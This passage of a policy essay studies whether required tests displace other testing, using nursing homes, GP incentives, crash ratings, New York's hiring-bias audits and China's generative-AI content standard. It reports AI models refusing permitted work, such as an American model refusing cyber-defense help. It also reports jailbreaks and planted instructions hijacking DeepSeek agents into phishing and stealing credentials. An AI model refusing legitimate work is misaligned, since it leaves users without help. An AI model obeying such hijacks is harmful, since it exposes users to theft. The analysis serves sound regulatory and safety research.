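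The extra citations concerned residents' quality of life and the way homes were run. Unpublished aspects of care itself hardly changed. Lu tentatively suggests that nurses shifted some time from those aspects to the published measures, but that some of their work benefited both. Nonprofit homes responded just as much as for-profit ones.

The inspections in this paper end in September 2002, so they cover only the first few months. Citation counts also depend on the inspector, and publicity could have made inspectors in the pilot states stricter. However, stricter inspectors would probably have issued more citations for care as well. Lu warns against assuming that residents were worse off overall, since the published measures may have mattered most to their health.

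*Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) found more favorable results. After nursing homes' scores were published, care improved overall on both published and unpublished measures. Unpublished measures improved most at homes whose published scores were high or rising, but stayed the same or got worse at low-scoring homes.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Werner, Konetzka and Kruse looked at clinical care, which is close to what the agency published, and Lu's companion paper found little change there either. The clear losses in Lu's data were in quality of life and administration, which are less closely related to what was published. Good managers at some homes may also have been improving everything, and would have done so without publication, which would make publication look more helpful than it was.

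*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2009) studied patients who had just left hospital, comparing nursing homes whose results were published with small homes that were exempt. Two of the three published measures improved. The rate of preventable returns to hospital, which the agency did not publish, did not improve significantly.

### Cheating is a separate problem

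When a nursing home has nurses spend less time talking with residents and more time preventing falls, it neglects conversation, but residents do fall less. A home can get the same good score by not reporting falls, even though its residents fall as often as before. Adding more measures might reduce the neglect, but a dishonest home could falsify those too.

American nursing homes provide examples of both. The US health department's inspector general (OIG) checked whether homes had reported falls that caused major injury, and found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported them. In *The Quality Measures Domain in Nursing Home Compare*, Konetzka, Davila and colleagues (2022) note that published rates of bad outcomes fell dramatically once publication began, but question the scores of homes that do well on data they report themselves and badly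 in inspections.

In Britain, Ho, Mercer and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from the rest of the year, and were right at the target. Some of the first-year gains in care that earned payments may have had a more innocent cause, better record-keeping. Five of the six largest gains in Doran and colleagues' data were for writing down whether patients smoked, and some doctors had probably been asking already without recording the answer.

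*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes also raise staffing and improve care for inspections, but that nearly all of the improvement disappears once the inspection ends. Inspectors therefore see better care than residents usually get, even though nobody falsifies anything.

### What happened when the list changed

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. In The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017), IIHS announced that ten midsize cars had earned good ratings on that side. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), none of the cars tested had a poor or marginal structure, and the most urgent remaining problem was poor head protection from passengers' airbags and belts.

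This is much better than the 2016 SUV results, but it isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. The vehicles were in a different class, and sixteen months is a short time to redesign a car, so some of the midsize models may have been sound on both sides all along.

IIHS developed the small-overlap test after looking for dangers that its moderate-overlap test missed. By 2012 virtually every new vehicle earned a good rating in the moderate-overlap test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS studied frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with good moderate-overlap ratings and found that about a quarter were small-overlap crashes.

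Nursing-home ratings also became broader. In *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), Lu told a Senate committee that the five-star system, which the government introduced in 2008, relies heavily on inspectors' citations. The published ratings therefore gave homes a reason to care about standards that the 2002 measures had left out. Lu reported that homes then competed for higher ratings, but did not say whether the losses of 2002 were reversed.

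Ho, Mercer and colleagues found data on 31 indicators that the British scheme removed from its list and stopped paying for. Three years after payment stopped, recorded performance was typically 12.8 points below the earlier trend. For seven complicated tasks, such as checking the feet of people with diabetes, it was typically 46 points below.

These estimates are more reliable than the ones for unpaid care, because performance was steady before the payments stopped and England kept the scheme after Scotland abolished it in 2016. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries and found that Scottish performance had fallen on 12 of 16 indicators within a year. Some of the decline is probably because doctors stopped recording care they still provide.

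Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, studied checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use for people with serious mental illness. Uptake fell as soon as an incentive scheme dropped these checks and rose as soon as it restored them. Doctors evidently respond to what is on the list, so a longer list gets more checks done. But the gains may last only while a check stays on the list, which matters for any plan to change required tests over time.

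### Which of these conditions apply to AI developers?

Nearly all this evidence concerns effort on tasks that people already knew about, such as teaching history or checking blood sugar. A developer may also overlook a failure that nobody has thought to look for, and no study of schools or doctors' practices measures the search for unknown failures. The closest parallel is IIHS's discovery that cars with top ratings were still failing in small-overlap crashes. IIHS, which set the test, did the searching, and manufacturers followed.

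Among known tasks, required work most clearly displaced unrequired work when both had to be done in the same hours. American schools moved time from science and social studies to reading after 2002, even though they had more money. AI developers also have limited time before a release, but much of their testing is automated, and a company can run two automated tests at once far more easily than a teacher can give two lessons at once. If required AI tests displace other work, it will therefore probably be mainly work that needs skilled people, such as reading transcripts closely or inventing new tests.

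Unmeasured work declined little when it resembled the measured work. In Lu's companion paper, the unpublished aspects of clinical care held steady while quality of life got worse. By analogy, a required test for help with biological weapons should do little harm to testing for help with chemical weapons, since the two can share experts and methods. Testing for sycophancy is more likely to suffer, because it takes different skills and often much longer conversations.

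Displacement should also be greater when the reward is large and new. British doctors had up to a quarter of their income at stake, and on-screen prompts reminded them of the paid tasks during consultations. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. A bonus for quantity led them to sacrifice quality, which was not rewarded. The effect was stronger among workers who normally earned a flat wage than among those already paid by the piece.

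California's SB 53 offers no such reward, and the largest developers were already running many of the tests it describes, so the British results probably overstate how much the law displaces other testing. China's standard is more like the doctors' scheme because it sets a pass mark. If Lu's finding about nonprofit nursing homes also applies to AI developers, their good intentions may not make much difference in either country.

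A second tester can cover what the first one misses, as foreign crash tests did for the RAV4. Large AI developers also sell in several jurisdictions, and outside researchers test their models. Having several testers helps only if they test for different things, and no law or code described earlier names sycophancy.

IIHS also had independent records of failures, which AI regulators mostly lack. Police record a fatal crash whether or not the manufacturer reports it, so researchers can look for deaths in cars that passed every test. When a chatbot gradually makes someone's delusions worse, there may be no record outside the company's own logs.

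## What did New York's hiring-bias audits leave out?

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results, so outsiders can see which kinds of bias auditors measured and which they skipped. Since enforcement began in July 2023, researchers have collected the published audits, interviewed auditors and searched hundreds of employers' websites. State auditors have also examined how the city enforces the law.

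### How age and disability dropped out

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, exactly the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. Even then, the employer might have a defense against a discrimination claim, for example that the tool measures something the job requires.

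Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but employers still care about the four-fifths rule because other discrimination laws apply. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law. Nine described the rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients.

The required calculations are a minimum. Under the law the New York City Council passed, an audit "shall include but not be limited to" a test for race and sex bias. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lists what an audit must contain "at a minimum" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor can therefore also calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 40 or for disabled applicants.

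The original bill called for an audit against the city's whole anti-discrimination code, which covers age, disability, marital status, caregiver status and several other characteristics, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*. The version that the council passed by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021 kept only race, ethnicity and sex. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that this was the worst thing about the revision. Fortune (2021) reported a related complaint that the bill now effectively required employers only to meet their existing duties under federal civil rights law.

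It isn't clear why the council narrowed the list. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues blame industry lobbying, citing Groves and colleagues. But the lobbying Groves and colleagues describe was mostly about which tools the law should cover, and the public comments they analyzed date from January 2023, more than a year after the council dropped age and disability. Convenience may also have mattered. The law takes its categories from a federal form on which larger employers already report the race and sex of their workforce, and the form doesn't cover age or disability.

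### What the published audits covered

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. Nearly every audit gave results only for the race and sex categories that the law required.

Employers may have tested more than they published. Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed also sold data management help, AI ethics training or legal advice, and one said the law had prompted clients to think more generally about responsible use of AI. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, whose authors conduct these audits, argues that mathematical tests alone can't capture the effects of biased software. Its authors based their audit criteria partly on their own experience of assessing ethical risks.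 So the law led to some broader work, but the public record hardly ever shows that this work covered other groups of applicants.

In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all men with all women.

Gerchick and colleagues' 53% figure is a share of audits, whereas *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) counted individual ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8 in an earlier set of 13 reports. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. The group with the highest rate in each of these three sets always has a ratio of 1, which leaves 20 that could be lower. If each of those had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about 46% of audits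 would have at least one low ratio. It is therefore common for an audit to have a low ratio even if most individual ratios are 0.8 or higher, and some low ratios will be due to chance in very small groups.

### Applicants who left the form blank

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must report how many such people there were, but leaves them out of the ratios. The city bars auditors from inferring race or sex from other information. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that some do so anyway, often from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split.

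To show how much the missing people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

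In the sample audit in the city's rule, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. The sample also lists 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. Suppose none of them stated their race.

| Assumption about the 250 unknown applicants | Black applicants selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
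| Ignore them, as the rule does | 170 of 390 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 170 of 640 | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected them all | 420 of 640 | 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 38 are Black, in line with the known applicants, and the tool rejected all 38 | 170 of 428 | 39.7% | 0.77 |

A group with a reported ratio of 0.84 could therefore have anything from a severe disadvantage to a clear advantage. Even under the milder assumption about who the missing people are, the true ratio could be below 0.8.

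Gerchick and colleagues repeated this for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. When they assigned all the missing applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the lower limits were below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The 70% figure describes an extreme case, since the same missing people can't belong to every group at once. The authors preferred it because they doubted that people who withhold their race or sex are a random sample of applicants. Both figures show how often a reported ratio can't rule out a gap that the four-fifths rule would flag, not how many tools discriminate. Auditors could narrow the range by also reporting how many applicants of unknown race or sex the tool selected, but the law doesn't require that.

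### What a good ratio can hide

Even with complete data, a tool can score well on the required calculation and still treat groups very differently in use.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor measures the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps between groups at every point in the range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

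Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women while another does the reverse, each has a ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), doesn't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data. Gerchick and colleagues suspected that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue, included results from the same analyses.

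The law also sets few rules about which data an auditor should choose. Companies can currently use data from any place or period, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend limiting audits to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York City. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give excellent results. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. One of these audits gave made-up applicants random scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

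Finally, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's sample audit, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to Native American women, at 0.79, and an auditor could omit it because they are 17 of about 2,600 applicants. The exception is statistically sensible, since selecting eight of these women instead of seven would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. But Wright and colleagues found that auditors had used the exception to omit about a fifth of all ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

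### Most employers published nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

An employer with no audit report may still be following the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. "Substantially" broadly means that the tool's output counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. Two companies can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider can't tell who is right. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright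 and colleagues call this "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

Some employers also seem to have withheld bad results. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Employers have reason to hide a low ratio because a federal agency or an applicant's lawyer could use it against them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

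The city gave employers little reason to fear that fine. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

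*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department received only two complaints over the period. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place.

The low number of complaints is weak evidence of how well employers were complying, since applicants can rarely tell whether an employer has used such a tool. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI conducts these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

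### Age bias outside the audits

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a case in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused a tutoring company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled in 2023. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have looked at age, and the law might not have covered the software at all. Groves and colleagues note that the law's definition of covered tools excludes those whose weights people set by hand, even if the weights are deliberately discriminatory. An age limit could be set this way.

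A larger case involves Workday, whose recruitment software many big employers use. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join, but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

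Both disputes began before New York City started enforcing its law, so the law can't have caused the alleged failures. But the disputes show that the missing categories matter, because a Local Law 144 audit doesn't have to measure two of the three kinds of bias alleged against Workday.

A balanced overall result for men and women can also mask disparities by age or salary range. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with it and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women aged 46 to 55 had an impact ratio of 0.77, and women of all ages had a ratio of 0.79 for being shortlisted for jobs with mid-range salaries.

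The paper argues that a New York-style audit would have missed both gaps. This is clearly true of the gap involving age. But an auditor might have found the shortlisting gap by examining shortlisting separately, because Local Law 144 applies to any stage at which a tool screens applicants. The law doesn't cover tools that search résumé banks or invite people to apply, so the audits it requires wouldn't measure bias at that stage.

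### Did the law narrow the search?

The published audits are a clear example of auditors doing little more than the law required. They reported almost nothing beyond race and sex, even though the law let auditors add age and disability and critics had complained publicly about the omission more than a year before enforcement began.

None of these studies shows that the law displaced other testing, meaning that employers or vendors used to test for age or disability bias and cut back when it arrived. Gerchick and colleagues' collection starts in July 2023, so it can't show what anyone tested before then. Wright and colleagues describe third-party auditing of these tools as a new industry, which suggests that many employers had never commissioned an audit of any kind. For those employers, the law added a test for race and sex bias without replacing an earlier one. Eticas built a narrower product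 for Local Law 144, which shows how the law shaped what auditors sold. But a cut in age testing would show up only in older contracts and audit plans, which companies keep private.

It is also uncertain whether the law caused the gap in age testing, because most employers would probably have published nothing about age without it either. The council's original bill is a more useful comparison. Auditors followed the final list of categories so closely that a list including age would probably have produced at least some published results on age, though these would have been incomplete, since many audits lack complete data even on race and sex. If so, the council's decision in 2021 did more to determine what auditors looked for than any later decision by the auditors.

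Weak enforcement helps explain why so few employers published audits, and perhaps why Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use. It doesn't explain why the published audits left out age. The employers that published audits complied despite facing little risk of a fine, and their audits still covered only race and sex. Stricter enforcement would probably have produced more audits of race and sex, not audits of age.

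Legal risk gave employers another reason to stop there. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body protects an employer from being sued over results it publishes to comply with a local law. An employer that publishes a low ratio for older applicants takes on that risk without being required to.

Weak enforcement also makes New York City a poor place to look for displacement. In the 100-evaluator-day example, the law shifted the developer's effort because the penalty doubled the value of the required test. A fine that almost nobody expects to pay would shift very little effort. If the department now enforces the law as it has promised, employers will have a stronger reason to spend their testing budget on calculating the required ratios rather than on any voluntary age or disability testing.

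## What do required tests for harmful content miss?

China gives developers a stronger reason than New York City does to fit their products to a required test, because its content test has a pass mark. The text of the test is public, so anyone can see which harms it covers. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese developers would have tested more widely without the test.

### The Chinese question banks

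A national standards committee, TC260, wrote the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is based on it and has the same title (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Some of the companies that the current standard covers helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax.

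Both versions list the same 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to pornography and harmful falsehoods;
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, gender, age and health;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or endangering someone's physical or mental health;
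- two failures that matter most in sensitive uses such as medical advice, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

The provider writes three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
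| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender, with at least 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can pass while failing every question about one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions may include only 20 about defamation, and a model that failed all 20 would lose one percentage point. It could fail every question on nine such risks and still score about 91% if its other answers were acceptable.

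### A limit on refusing harmless questions

A model that refused every question would never produce harmful content, so it would pass the first two tests. It would fail the third, which allows at most 15 refusals in a sample of 300 harmless questions. An overcautious model is likely to avoid many of the 13 subjects these questions cover, such as China's political system and its ethnic groups.

This limit matters because rewarding a developer only for avoiding harmful answers encourages it to make the model refuse too much, just as a required bias test can draw effort away from sycophancy testing. The third bank measures refusals, which gives the developer a reason to avoid both harmful answers and excessive refusals. The 2025 version weakens that reason slightly because the 5% figure now appears only in an appendix of reference methods, though the main text still requires models to answer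 all questions that aren't extreme or designed to produce illegal content.

The limit also applies to all topics combined. A bank of 500 harmless questions may include only 20 about ethnicity, or 4%, so a model could refuse all of them and usually still pass. The test counts only refusals, so a bland or one-sided answer doesn't lower the score. And because the provider writes the banks, it has a lot of influence over which questions about Chinese history count as harmless.

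Over-refusal causes trouble outside politics too. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Kristy Loke describes a cyber incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defenders used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after an American one refused to help with cyber defense. China's limit might not catch a refusal like that, because cybersecurity isn't one of the 13 subjects.

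### What a model that passes could still do

The 2024 version told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for any of these, and the 2025 version drops the passage. Testers might come across some weapons instructions when they ask about promoting terrorism or about content that other laws prohibit, but a provider can pass without a dedicated test for them.

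The current standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, such as attempts to hijack a model. Its reference method for checking this is to look for monitoring systems, plans and logs, not to attack the model and count how often the attack works.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran attacks of this kind on DeepSeek's models in 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

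These results show that a model from a country with a detailed content test can be very easy to misuse, but not that the test caused this. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI's comparison group was three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Both companies put more work than most into safety, so a comparison with a less careful American developer might have shown a smaller gap.

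CAISI also has a political interest in the result. It evaluated DeepSeek under President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responding that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

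Politics also influenced what CAISI chose to measure. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for one DeepSeek model at only 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also included a "CCP alignment score".

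 The NIST report compares Kimi's score with those of American and other Chinese models.

The Chinese standard counts harming the "national image" as a risk, so regulators did not overlook these answers by accident, and might well prefer some of the answers that CAISI marked as failures. The US government has preferences too, and has written rules on political neutrality for AI that federal agencies buy.

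### What developers tested beyond the list

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

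These figures count only the testing that companies publish. Companies send the results of the required content assessment to the regulator, so a model could pass it and still count as having no disclosure. The 857 releases from nine companies also almost certainly include many minor versions, which may not need separate reports.

Developers outside China leave similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so it has reason to grade harshly, but that applies to all three companies. The previous winter, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had found major gaps in what Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed about their risk assessments. It found the same gaps at xAI and Meta, which China's content test can't explain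 because both companies are American.

The best evidence that Chinese developers do no more than the government requires comes from conversations. Graylin, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reports that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules, which they already found burdensome, but they paid little attention to weapons misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

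Several people at the conference offered another explanation, that American export controls leave Chinese labs with too little computing power to test properly. They have an interest in saying this because they want the controls lifted. But if they are right, computing power is a fixed budget like the 100 evaluator-days, and required tests could displace others. The content test probably uses very little of that budget, since a company that serves the public can easily run 2,000 questions through its model. Staff time is a more plausible constraint, because the reference methods call for new test questions every month and weekly updates to a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

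### More testing for severe risks since 2025

Chinese researchers have become more interested in other risks while the content test has stayed in force. In 2024, Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that studies AI safety and advises companies on it, noticed that evaluation researchers were increasingly studying power-seeking and chemical and biological misuse as well as toxicity, bias and content security. Universities do much of this work. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

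Commercial developers moved more slowly. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and others signed a safety pledge that proposed a system for testing models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned foreign readers against taking this as proof that China shared their concerns. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials have often used it to mean social stability. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia, did publish results from tests for severe risks.

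Official bodies then began to name these risks more often. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models in a framework that TC260 released in September 2025. In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added severe risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Companies register for CAICT's tests, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, whereas the content assessment is a condition of offering a service.

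In July 2026 President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech, the first time he is known to have done so. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that the remark doesn't show that China's leaders share the international safety community's worries about misaligned AI.

Some developers have since gone well beyond the 31 risks. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed releasing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, for two weeks of further testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and brought in vetted security partners.

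DeepSeek went further by paying Concordia AI for an outside evaluation, published in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia still has a commercial interest in being hired again.

The content test did not stop Chinese developers from looking for other failures, though it may have delayed them. Z.ai's decision to do extra testing followed from what its model could do, and came after officials had started to talk about severe risks. Either could have prompted it, and neither required a change to the 31 risks.

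### How lower toxicity scores hurt minority groups

Researchers in the United States and Britain had already found, using tests that no law required, that improving a content score can make a model worse in other ways. Many researchers chose to measure toxicity with Perspective API, which was trained on online comments to estimate how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion.

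Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three ways to make a language model less toxic. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from its training data, steered its internal calculations away from toxic text, and had it write up to four versions of a passage so a filter could pick a low-scoring one. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and checked whether any scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

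The original model produced at least one continuation scored as toxic for 87% of toxic prompts and 44% of harmless ones. Combining all three methods cut these figures to 8% and 1%. Human raters also found less toxicity, so the improvement was partly real. But after the strongest treatments, raters judged most of the remaining very high-scoring texts harmless. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

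That model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, performing about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The original model had predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered one did worse on those about women. Its predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

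Xu, Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using four methods (*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, 2021). They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

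Stronger treatment widened the gap. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times higher on African-American English than on White-aligned English, and one method at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 prompts also found that the treated models wrote worse text after prompts in African-American English, often by changing the subject.

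Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labeled comments used to train the methods. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistook it for abuse. Because real abuse often targets minorities, words for those groups also appeared in many toxic comments. As a result, the methods suppressed the dialect and those words along with the abuse.

A developer can look for this kind of side effect and still miss it. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text at least a fraction ε of the time, it can't raise the model's average prediction error on a text of *n* words or word-pieces by more than

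−ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about women and accepts everything else. The system would almost never write about women, but its error on a text of 100 word-pieces would rise by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046, from the original model's error of about 2.4.

These models were far smaller than modern chatbots, so the exact figures won't carry over. But Chinese providers also have to filter their training data, and the standard's reference methods include keyword lists and classifiers. A keyword list meant to catch ethnic discrimination could easily remove harmless text about an ethnic minority. The required tests might not reveal this, since a model can answer a question about that minority badly without refusing it.

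### The wrong property or a poor measure?

A test can fail to measure the property it is meant to measure, a problem researchers call poor construct validity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed about 110 critical studies of AI tests and found this problem. The review also found "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody thought to test for, which need a different remedy.

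China's required tests don't cover self-copying or loss of control because neither is among the 31 listed risks. A provider could write more and better questions about those risks and still learn almost nothing about whether its model would evade human control, so it would need a different test for that.

Some of the other gaps exist because the standard measures properties it names poorly, and narrowing them doesn't require a longer list of risks. A separate pass mark for each risk would reveal when a model fails every question about defamation. Adding jailbreaks to the question banks would reveal some of the harmful answers that CAISI obtained.

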